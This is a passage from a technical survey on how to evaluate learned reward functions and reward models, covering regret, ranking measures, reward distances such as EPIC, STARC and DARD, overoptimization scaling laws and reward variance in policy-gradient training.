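When selection depends on the top of the ranking, one remedy is a measure that gives the top more weight. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, which scored Y above X on the five flats, gives the 1,000-option function 0.994. This is lower than its pairwise accuracy of 99.9% but still high, because the weights fall slowly down the ranking and the 999 correctly ordered options outweigh the one mistake. Counting only the first ten positions lowers the score to 0.89, and counting only the first lowers it to 0.50, the average for a random choice. The cut-off therefore has to match how selective the eventual choice will be.

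Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that the reward's accuracy among the best responses matters more as training continues. They assume that the learned reward depends only on a response's true quality, and derive a formula for the result of training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Suppose a correct reward would produce a policy whose average response beats 90% of the starting model's responses. By their formula, a reward that reverses the order of the best tenth lowers this to 89%, while one that reverses the worst tenth makes almost no difference. If the penalty is weak enough for a correct reward to reach 99%, reversing the best tenth lowers the result to 91%.

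Their assumption rules out the kind of error in the 1,000-option example, since two responses of equal quality always get equal scores. In that example, the learned utility ranks the truly best options correctly relative to one another, so a useful measure has to start from the options that the model scores highest. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes averaging the true quality of a top share of responses, chosen by model score. For the top 1% of the 1,000 options, this average is about 9% below what a perfect ranking would give. The proposed measure also divides by the average quality of all responses, so adding a constant to every true utility changes the result. Subtracting the average instead avoids this.

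Measures of this kind are practical because scoring a response usually takes much less work than judging its true quality. A developer can score 10,000 responses and have people judge only the top 100.

However, a low correlation among the top-scored options is not a reliable sign that choosing by score works badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation becomes negative under some heavy-tailed errors, but it also falls towards zero when the errors are normal. With normal errors and an overall correlation of 0.9, the correlation within the top-scored 1% is only 0.54, but best-of-n sampling still keeps 90% of the gain.

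It is less clear how often real reward models fail among their top-scored responses. In public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, Gui and colleagues compared the responses in each model's top-scored eighth with the average response. The top eighth was worse in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. In one, choosing the top-scored of 32 programs produced a correct program 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. But ordinary pairwise accuracy was about as good as the top-eighth measure at predicting where a limit on n, the number of responses to choose from, would help. So averages mostly revealed the failures in these data, although 32 responses per prompt can't reveal errors that matter only when n is in the thousands.

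### When regret itself misleads

Regret reflects the full loss from choosing the bad option, but it depends on which options are available, as in the flats example, so it can be very unstable. Removing the bad option from the 1,000 changes regret from 3.2 to 0, but changes the correlation only from 0.99 to 1. Small tests can also easily miss the bad option. If each test draws 10 of the 1,000 options at random, it has a 1% chance of including the bad one, so there is a 60% chance that 50 tests all give a regret of 0.

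Regret also doesn't measure errors about options that nobody chooses. For example, the learned function Y ranks the three poor flats in reverse order, an error that would show up in rank agreement.

Finally, regret mixes errors in the learned utility with failures of the search. Nobody can check every possible essay or driving policy, so the option found, a, may not be the one that the learned utility ranks highest, $\hat a$. If $a^*$ is the best option by true utility, then

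$$u(a^*) - u(a) = \big[u(a^*) - u(\hat a)\big] + \big[u(\hat a) - u(a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the regret caused by the learned utility's errors under a perfect search. The second is the effect of an imperfect search, and it can be negative. Checking only 100 of the 1,000 options gives an average regret of 0.98, compared with 3.24 for checking them all. The weak search therefore hides most of the effect of the learned utility's errors, and improving it would make the outcome worse. When the true utility is known, the right baseline is the regret from running the same search on it. Here that baseline is 0.73, so only 0.25 of the 0.98 is due to the learned utility.

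### Maximum regret when the true utility is unknown

Calculating regret normally requires the true utility. Craig Boutilier and co-authors developed a version for preference elicitation, the task of choosing which questions to ask a person before recommending something. It uses the whole set U of utility functions that are consistent with the person's answers so far. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the maximum regret of a decision d as the most that it could lose under any function in the set:

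$$MR(d, U) = \max_{u \in U}\ \max_{d'}\ \big[u(d') - u(d)\big].$$

The system then recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a flat-hunter cares about size and location, with a weight w on size and 1 − w on location. A large flat far from the centre rates 10 for size and 0 for location, so its utility is 10w. A small central flat rates 0 and 10, so its utility is 10(1 − w). A medium flat rates 6 on both, so its utility is 6. At first w could be anything from 0 to 1. When asked to compare the medium and large flats, the flat-hunter chooses the medium one, so w is at most 0.6. They then choose the central flat over the medium one, so w is at most 0.4.

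| Possible values of w | Maximum regret, large flat | Maximum regret, central flat | Maximum regret, medium flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Before any questions, the medium flat is the safest recommendation. After two answers, the central flat is certain to be at least as good as the others, although w could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. More questions would bring the learned utility closer to the true one but wouldn't improve the decision. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Darius Braziunas and Boutilier apply the method to options with many features, where each answer puts a linear constraint on the utilities.

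A simple way to choose questions is to ask the one that appears to offer the largest immediate reduction in maximum regret. A drawback, according to *UCP-Networks* (2013), is that two questions may be useful together even if neither helps alone. The paper considers the worst-case criterion reasonable when nothing is known about how likely the different utility functions are. When such information is available, guarding against a very unlikely utility function can lead to a needlessly cautious choice.

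The guarantee also requires every answer to be correct. One mistaken answer can exclude the true utility from the set. The calculated maximum regret may then be 0 even though the actual regret is large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has some chance of being a mistake, so no number of answers can rule out a utility function with certainty, and the maximum regret over all the utility functions never falls.

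## Simulations in which the true utility is known

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true utility and can therefore calculate regret exactly. They produce learned utilities, either by altering the true one or by running a learning method on simulated answers, and score each with the measures being tested. They then find the option or policy that ranks highest under each learned utility and calculate how much less true utility it gives than the best choice. A useful measure should track this loss, ideally even in tasks not used in the measurement.

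### Comparing weights or comparing outcomes

Robotics researchers often assume that a user's reward for a path is a weighted sum of the path's features, such as its length and how close it comes to people. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures used in simulations of this problem and sorts most of them into two classes.

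Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights w' with the true weights w. One is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{weight similarity} = \frac{w' \cdot w}{\lVert w'\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the weights are proportional. Another is the mean squared error of the weights. Reward-based measures instead let the robot plan the best path by the learned weights, then judge that path by the true ones. The result can be the path's true reward, its ratio to the best possible reward (the relative reward), or the difference between the two, which is regret. A smaller third class, which includes pairwise accuracy, measures how well the learned weights predict choices. It doesn't require the true weights, but the result depends on which choices are in the test set.

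Weight similarity is the same for every task but ignores the planner, whereas reward-based measures include the planner but apply to only one task.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's main example is a vehicle that drives at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn, within limits. The user wants short paths with little jerk (sudden changes in acceleration, which make the ride uncomfortable), and gives length and jerk a weight of 0.5 each. Estimate A gives length a weight of 0.4 and jerk 0.6, and estimate B reverses these weights. Both estimates have a weight similarity of 0.98 and the same mean squared error. In the first task, A leads to a regret of 0.08 and B to a regret of 0.52. In a second task with a different goal, A's regret is 0.17 and B's is 0. Weight similarity therefore can't distinguish the two estimates, and choosing the one with lower regret in the first task would mean choosing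 the one that does worse in the second.

This happens because the best path doesn't change smoothly with the weights. When the vehicle has to get round an obstacle, many different weights may lead to the same tight path round one side. Once the weight on length is high enough, the planner switches to the other side. A small error in the weights therefore has no effect in the middle of such a range, but it can make the chosen path much worse at the edge.

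### How bad the worst case can be

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two theorems about the worst case. First, if the weight similarity is less than 1, regret has no upper limit. Second, even when relative reward is close to 1 in one task, it can be arbitrarily close to 0 in another.

The first theorem is partly about the scale of the costs. Suppose one path has costs of 24 for length and 10 for jerk, and another has costs of 10 and 20. The totals are 15.6 and 16 under A's weights, so the vehicle takes the first path. They are 17 and 15 under the user's weights, so the regret is 2. If all the costs were 1,000 times as large, the regret would be 2,000, but the weight similarity would still be 0.98.

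Proportional losses can be limited for particular estimates. The user weights length and jerk equally, and the ratio of these weights in A and B is off by a factor of at most 1.5. As long as both features are penalties, neither estimate can lead to a path whose true penalty is more than 1.5 times that of the best path. There is no such limit when features can be either good or bad, because a path's benefits and penalties may nearly cancel.

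### Three robot tasks

To see how the measures behave outside the worst case, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three kinds of task: a version of the vehicle task with closeness to people as a third feature, a driving simulator with four features, and a robot arm serving drinks, with eight features. For each run, they drew 100 sets of weights at random, picked some as the users' true weights, and treated all 100 as possible estimates. They repeated this 40 times, which gave 1,000 combinations of user and task. For each combination, they calculated correlations across the estimates.

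| | Vehicle | Driving simulator | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight similarity and relative reward: mean Pearson correlation | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Same, mean Spearman's rho | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Relative reward in training and test tasks: mean Pearson correlation | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Same, mean Spearman's rho | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Weight similarity was a poor guide to reward in all three, and its correlation with reward varied widely around the averages. In the vehicle task, the Pearson correlation for individual combinations ranged from −0.3 to 0.96. For one user, estimates with a weight similarity of about 0.95 had a rescaled relative reward below 0.25. In other cases, nearly every estimate with a similarity above 0.5 did almost as well as the true weights. The correlation can be low in these easy cases too, but this matters little because almost any estimate would do.

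Reward in one task predicted reward in another better than weight similarity did, at least for the robot arm. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the link between training and test tasks weak for the driving simulator, but only the Pearson correlation was weak. Spearman's rho was 0.76, so the estimates usually ranked in roughly the same order in both tasks. Even for the robot arm, the correlation was negative in some cases.

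They suggest testing on several tasks, perhaps chosen because the estimate is likely to do badly in them. They also acknowledge that their planning problems were simple. Another limitation is that none of the estimates came from a learning method. Two random sets of weights have an average similarity of only about 0.76 to 0.80 in these tasks, well below the 0.98 of A and B. A real learning method would also fit the user's answers, so most of its errors would be ones that those answers didn't reveal. The correlations might differ for such errors.

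### Reward distances in random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger simulation to compare STARC with EPIC, DARD and many variants. They generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. From any state, an action could usually lead to only about five other states. They created 16 pairs of random reward functions per environment, some with added shaping or a different scale. Because two random reward functions are nearly always unrelated, the researchers moved from the first function in each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the result of each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons between functions that ranged from very similar to unrelated.

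For each comparison, they found the best policy under each reward function. They then used each function to measure the regret of the other's best policy, as a share of the range from the worst policy to the best, and averaged the two results. Half the weight in this average therefore goes to the regret of the true reward's best policy under the learned reward, which matters little in practice.

The simulations tested 223 distances. Most combined a method for standardising the rewards, one for removing differences of scale, and one for measuring the remaining gap. The table gives the correlation with regret for some of them.

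| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between the original rewards | 0.304 |
| Same, after scaling both to the same length | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with straight-line distance | 0.856 |
| STARC, with the sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |
| EPIC's standard form, with a poor choice of norms | 0.052 |

Removing differences of scale doubled the correlation, and removing shaping raised it further. STARC also removes redistribution over next states, which probably explains much of its remaining advantage. Skalse and colleagues paired the standard forms of STARC and EPIC with the same norms, and STARC's had the higher correlation in 40 of 42 cases.

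The choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice between published distances. DARD's standard form reached a correlation of 0.861 with better norms, slightly above STARC with straight-line distance. The highest correlation, 0.876, was for a variant that isn't strictly a STARC distance because it removes shaping but not redistribution. This variant gave little weight to unlikely transitions, which may have had an effect similar to removing redistribution.

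The worst version of EPIC's standard form had a correlation of 0.052. It scaled the rewards using a norm that ignores impossible transitions, then took the largest difference over all transitions, including impossible ones, so rewards that no policy could earn could determine the distance. STARC is less vulnerable to this problem because its standard form gives the same value to every outcome of an action. No STARC distance that corrected for scale had a correlation below 0.707.

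These results support STARC, but they don't show how well it would identify the better of two learned rewards in one environment. The correlations pool comparisons from all 192 environments, and many of these are between very different functions. Even a rough measure can distinguish a nearly correct reward from an unrelated one. Skalse and colleagues call the experiments indicative rather than conclusive about which STARC distance is best.

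### Estimating a distance from samples

Those environments were small enough to calculate every distance exactly. Skalse and colleagues also tested a STARC distance in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. The arm's positions and movements are continuous, so they had to estimate the distance from samples. On the scale they used, equivalent reward functions are 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41, and exact opposites 2.

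| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think this estimate was too high because it added up absolute values, so errors in the samples could not cancel. That doesn't explain why the last distance was too low. Independent noise in the two standard forms would explain both, because it makes any two functions look less related and so moves every distance towards 1.41. Estimates like these can still rank reward functions if the noise affects them all about equally, but they can't be used for a regret bound. A developer who got 0.90 for a learned reward couldn't tell whether it was equivalent to the true one or substantially wrong.

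EPIC had no such difficulty in a simpler task, where an agent moves along a line towards a goal. Gleave and colleagues estimated the distance between equivalent rewards at less than 0.001. Correlating the total rewards of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56 for one equivalent pair, because shaping changes an episode's total by an amount that depends on where the episode starts. A third method, which searched for the closest match among all equivalent versions of a reward, gave 0.58 because the search was inaccurate. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

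### Predicting performance in a new maze

Gleave and colleagues then tested whether EPIC could predict how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform. An agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. In a second maze the wall was in a different place, so a policy trained in the first maze would run into it.

They trained reward functions in four ways, using data generated from the true reward. One method learned from numerical reward labels and another from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour while training a policy to imitate the expert. One of these rewards depended only on states, and the other also depended on actions. They wrote a fifth reward by hand, the one that matches the true reward except near an out-of-the-way spot.

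They measured each distance in the first maze, using transitions from random actions, an expert, or a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in both mazes. The returns below are total true reward, and values closer to 0 are better.

| Reward used for training | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
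| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, with actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Planted error | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and this distinction held in the new maze. Policies trained from scratch on the adversarial method's rewards failed, although the policies trained alongside those rewards had done well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Judged only by those earlier policies, the rewards would have seemed good.

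EPIC was less informative about the two good rewards. The reward learned from reward labels was closer to the true reward by EPIC, but the one learned from comparisons led to a better policy in the new maze, better even than the policy trained on the true reward. That would be impossible with perfect optimisation, so the difference must come from how easy each reward was to train on.

The choice of transitions changed the EPIC distance of each of the four learned rewards by less than a factor of two and never changed their order. The closest-match method was far less stable. With random actions, it measured the states-only adversarial reward as 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons, but with the expert's actions, only twice as far.

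Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad sets of transitions. They report that these changed EPIC's ranking in only one case, but their figures show two. When the agent stayed in a small area away from the goal, the reward from labels had a distance of 0.705, almost the same as that of the states-only adversarial reward. When a policy went to the corner opposite the goal, the two adversarial rewards swapped places in the ranking.

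The planted error is a more serious problem. With random or expert transitions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the reward with this error than for any learned reward. The error was detectable only with the mixture. In a real application, nobody would know in advance which transitions would expose the error.

### Where EPIC gets the order wrong

Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC can rank learned rewards wrongly even when no error has been planted in them. In Reacher, they learned one reward from reward labels and another from comparisons, then trained a policy on each. The reward from labels led to a return of 82.3, almost the same as the true reward's 82.4, while the reward from comparisons led to only 32.8. Yet EPIC rated the reward from comparisons as closer to the true one, while DARD ranked the two correctly.

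| Learned reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | DARD, random | DARD, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From reward labels | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 32.8 |

Two further tests support their explanation that rewards for impossible transitions had distorted the EPIC distances. They wrote a reward that was correct for every possible transition and random for impossible ones. It produced good policies and had a DARD distance of 0, but its EPIC distance with random actions was 0.529. They also retrained the reward from labels on data that included impossible transitions, which reduced its EPIC distance from 0.182 to 0.027.

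DARD's distances are still hard to interpret on their own. With random actions, the good and bad rewards are only 0.014 apart, despite the large gap in returns. The good reward's distance with expert actions is nearly three times the bad reward's with random actions. DARD distances are therefore comparable only when they are computed on the same transitions.

In a second task, steering round moving balls, the policy trained on the true reward had the lowest return, at 9.6, compared with 12.0 for the policy trained on the reward learned from labels and 10.8 for the one trained on the reward learned from comparisons. The learned rewards were fitted to a shaped version of the true reward, which gave the agent more guidance during training. Returns from trained policies are therefore an imperfect standard for judging reward distances, even when the true reward is known.

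Nyanhongo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rewards that they knew to be equivalent, so the correct distance was always 0. They used 20 × 20 grids and averaged 200 simulations for each amount of data. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did little better than a correlation with no correction for shaping, while their own distance, SRRD, came much closer to 0. A measure that gave 0 for every pair of rewards would pass this test perfectly, but it would fail their other main test, which was to identify agents from their rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC on that second test in 22 of 28 combinations of setting and reward type, but neither test measured regret.

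### How simulated errors differ from real ones

The random environments leave out much of what makes real learned rewards go wrong. Skalse and colleagues drew the reward for each transition independently, whereas real rewards tend to be similar in similar situations, and so do a neural network's errors. Their method of moving from one random reward to another also usually spreads the error over many transitions, so it rarely produces a reward that is almost entirely correct but has one large error, as in the example of 1,000 options with one bad one. A high correlation with regret in these simulations is therefore weak evidence of how well a distance would measure such an error, and EPIC's results with the planted error suggest that a distance could fail badly there.

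The maze and robot-arm experiments are more realistic in this respect because they used the errors that trained networks made. But they compared only a few learned rewards, and the results depended on the task. DARD did better than EPIC in Reacher, but Wulfe and colleagues found DARD poorly suited to mazes like the one Gleave and colleagues used, where neighbouring transitions have very similar rewards. Each team also chose the tasks for testing its own distance.

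The simulated feedback was also unrealistic, because a known rule generated it from the true reward. Real people may notice some differences more readily than others, or have preferences that no single utility function can represent. These problems can cause systematic errors that more data would not remove. A simulation can include them only if the experimenter already knows what form they take.

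## Training runs in which one reward model stands in for the truth

Experimenters can't write a formula for the true worth of every response a language model might give, as they can for outcomes in a simulated grid or robot arm. They can instead treat one reward model as the truth, train language models on other reward models, and use the first to score the trained models' responses. This lets them calculate regret without asking people to judge the responses. In these experiments, pairwise accuracy predicts regret fairly well when the reward models differ mainly in random noise, but poorly when they differ in other ways.

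### The design

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" reward model, stood in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao et al. trained smaller reward models on these labels, used each one for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

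The stand-in's score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller models' own scores kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

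The formula implies that the better of two reward models can become the worse one as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose the first has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the second has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. At n = 10 the first gives the larger gain, 0.83 against 0.74, but at n = 10,000 the second does, 1.06 against 0.81. The gains are equal at an n of about 150. No single score given to each model before training could rank the two correctly at both n = 10 and n = 10,000.

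Gao and colleagues also tested whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They suspected so, but best-of-1,000 sampling gave only weak evidence for this.

How far it is worth optimising depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in. If the training data contain M comparisons and the policy may move a divergence of at most K from its starting point, the gain grows roughly as

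$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

A divergence of K is about enough to pick the best of $e^K$ responses, and the highest of N normal draws grows roughly as the square root of log N. But M comparisons can't identify the best of many more than M responses, so raising K much beyond log M gains nothing. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising K by only about 2.3. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

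### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the design to compare the measures. They trained ten reward models on the same roughly 105,000 comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the truth, with the other nine as learned utilities, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they optimised an 8-billion-parameter language model, either by choosing the best of 1,280 responses or by using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

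They measured the loss by the share of the possible gain that the language model achieved,

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where J is the average score from the stand-in truth, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised for the learned reward, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised for the stand-in truth with the same settings. They call this a measure of regret, but higher values are better. Using $\pi^*$ as the baseline allows for the limits of the optimiser.

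Pairwise accuracy on the prompts and responses of a public benchmark had a Spearman correlation with the share of the gain of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. It was worse at identifying the reward model with the largest share. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate of the nine reward models each time, found its rank by share of the gain, and averaged the reciprocal of that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 for a model that always ranked second and 0.31 for one chosen at random.

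They then collected five responses to each prompt, which let them calculate other measures within each prompt and average them. The table shows how well each measure predicted the share of the gain.

| Measure | Spearman correlation, best-of-n | Spearman correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
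| Discounted cumulative gain, normalised | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Share of gain from choosing the best of the five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Calibration error was almost useless. Doubling every reward changes the predicted choice probabilities, and so the calibration, but not which response scores highest. The gaps between the other six measures were small, about the size of the variation from one sample of responses to another.

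This near-tie is weak evidence about reward models in general, because randomly flipping labels makes the ten models differ mainly in how noisy they are. Suppose response i would win a comparison with probability p, and someone reverses a random share α of the labels. In the data, i then wins with probability α + (1 − 2α)p. As long as α is below one half, this still increases with p, so the flips don't favour any kind of response. They move every probability towards one half, which makes the right order harder to learn from limited data. Every measure ranks learned utilities in the same order when errors are independent and normal, so we would expect a near-tie if the experiment came close to that case.

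Reward models that favour long answers, for example, have errors of a different kind. The kind of error seems to matter, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was a much weaker predictor for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for models trained from different base models on the same data.

The choice of test responses mattered more than the choice of formula. Accuracy on the benchmark's own responses predicted best-of-n results (0.75) better than anything in the table, but predicted PPO results (0.61) worse than everything except calibration error. The most useful test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so errors in judging the best responses matter more.

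Symmetric measures such as accuracy and correlation are also limited because they are the same whichever of two reward models serves as the truth. The losses depended on that choice. When the model trained on unaltered labels served as the truth, its score hardly fell as n grew, but when the truth was the model trained with 15% of labels reversed, the score fell noticeably for nearly every other reward model.

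The figures are not very precise, since they are all based on ten reward models. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 for what appears to be the same PPO setting that gave 0.61 in the main results. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between measures are therefore no reason to prefer one over another.

A reward model that works well with one optimiser may not work well with another. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three ways of training a reward model gave similar results under best-of-n sampling, as scored by a 13-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the truth. But under PPO, two of the three quickly made the language model worse.

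### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Policy gradient methods such as PPO sample responses and make those that score above average more likely, with larger increases for higher scores. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, the policy barely changes, even if the scores rank the responses correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that a policy gives to a prompt x:

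$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where y and y' are two independent responses from the policy. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so comparisons between reward models make sense only after putting them on a common scale.

The learned function W, which ranked all five flats correctly, shows the problem. Its utilities were 10, 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, and the true ones were 10, 9, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a policy currently proposes B, C, D and E equally often and A almost never. After scaling both functions to have a variance of 1 over the five flats, the variance over the policy's proposals is 0.70 for the true utility and 0.001 for W. Training on W would teach the policy almost nothing about the large difference between B and C. When the options' outcomes are certain, picking the flat W scores highest causes no regret,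 but a gradual learner might take a very long time to find that flat.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on that time. If V is the average reward variance for the starting policy, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, so making V 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misranks almost every pair of responses, if the inaccurate model scores a single excellent response much higher than the rest.

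One experiment tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each of six reward models, with a seventh standing in for the truth. Five were ordinary reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the language model's own responses. Their accuracy on such responses was 59% to 66%, and their reward variance was 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth was a copy of the stand-in with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order, so its accuracy was 100% and its variance 0.11. Training on this copy raised the stand-in's score more slowly than training on less accurate models did. The unaltered stand-in had a variance of only 0.26, and in the first couple of passes through the data, training on an ordinary reward model raised the stand-in's score faster than training on the stand-in itself. With longer training, gains from the ordinary models levelled off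 sooner and could reverse.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship with accuracy can differ for other sets of models. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail to predict the gain in true reward, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

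Reward variance depends on the language model being trained as well as on the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate the responses that one language model tends to give, but score another's nearly alike. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four published reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

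None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

All the measures so far penalize any departure from the true utility function. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors make no difference to policy gradient training and others speed it up.

Their main result concerns a single prompt where each response y has its own adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. Training changes the weight at the rate

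$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the response and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A response therefore gains weight quickly only if it scores above average and is already fairly likely.

Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and 79 bad responses have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1% each. The average reward is −0.62. When the policy trains on the true reward, the best response's weight grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre response's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the probability of the best one falls at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 above average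 and very rare, so training almost stops.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, and only the best response scores above that, so its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues ran simulations with these three reward values and found the same pattern. They also proved that the delay caused by the mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Scoring a mediocre response too low is therefore a beneficial error when that response is initially more likely than the best one.

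An error is usually benign if the score wrongly given to a response is below the policy's starting average. Training generally doesn't make such a response more likely, so exactly how low its score is makes little difference, unless it is really the best response.

According to Shang and colleagues, errors on responses that the starting policy almost never gives are also benign. In policy gradient training, a response has little influence until the policy gives it often. Best-of-n sampling picks the bad option as soon as it appears, which is why one rare error led to a bad choice in the example of 1,000 options. But the theorem's guarantee is useful only for short training runs. In the simplest case, with rewards between −1 and 1, suppose we want the policy to stay within 1% of the one that the true reward would produce. After one unit of training time, the theorem guarantees this only if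 the wrongly scored responses had a combined starting probability below about one in two million. Each further unit makes this requirement about 22,000 times stricter. In the example above, one unit is only enough to raise the mediocre response's weight by roughly 0.3.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the limit with a small model that can be solved exactly. Two reward functions have the same largest error, 0.9, but one overrates rare, poor outputs and the other overrates a common output. As optimisation against the first function grew stronger, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67, then fell to 0.40. With the second, the true reward fell from the start. The errors on rare outputs did no visible harm until optimisation made those outputs common. A measure based only on the largest error would give the two functions the same score.

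A reward model can harm training by scoring a bad response above the best one. Less obviously, it can also do harm by giving a middling score to a bad response that is common at the start, because training can then stall on it as it would on a truly mediocre response. Shang and colleagues demonstrated this by training a language model to follow two instructions at once, where only following both counted as success. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half marks for following either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. The opposite happened for some pairs of instructions, so removing half marks does not always help.

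### An accuracy measure that ignores harmless mistakes

Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that leaves out some mistakes that are probably benign. Each test example has a prompt x, a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y_k^-$. Let $\bar r(x)$ be the average learned reward of the language model's own responses to x before training. The reward model passes the example if

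$$\max_k \hat r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{\hat r(x, y^+),\ \bar r(x)\big\},$$

and harm-aware accuracy is the share of examples that it passes. Ordinary accuracy has only $\hat r(x, y^+)$ on the right.

For example, suppose the language model's own responses score 0.3 on average. A reward model that gives the preferred response −0.2 and the worse one 0.1 ranks them in the wrong order, but it passes because training would make neither more likely. If it gave the worse response 0.5, it would fail.

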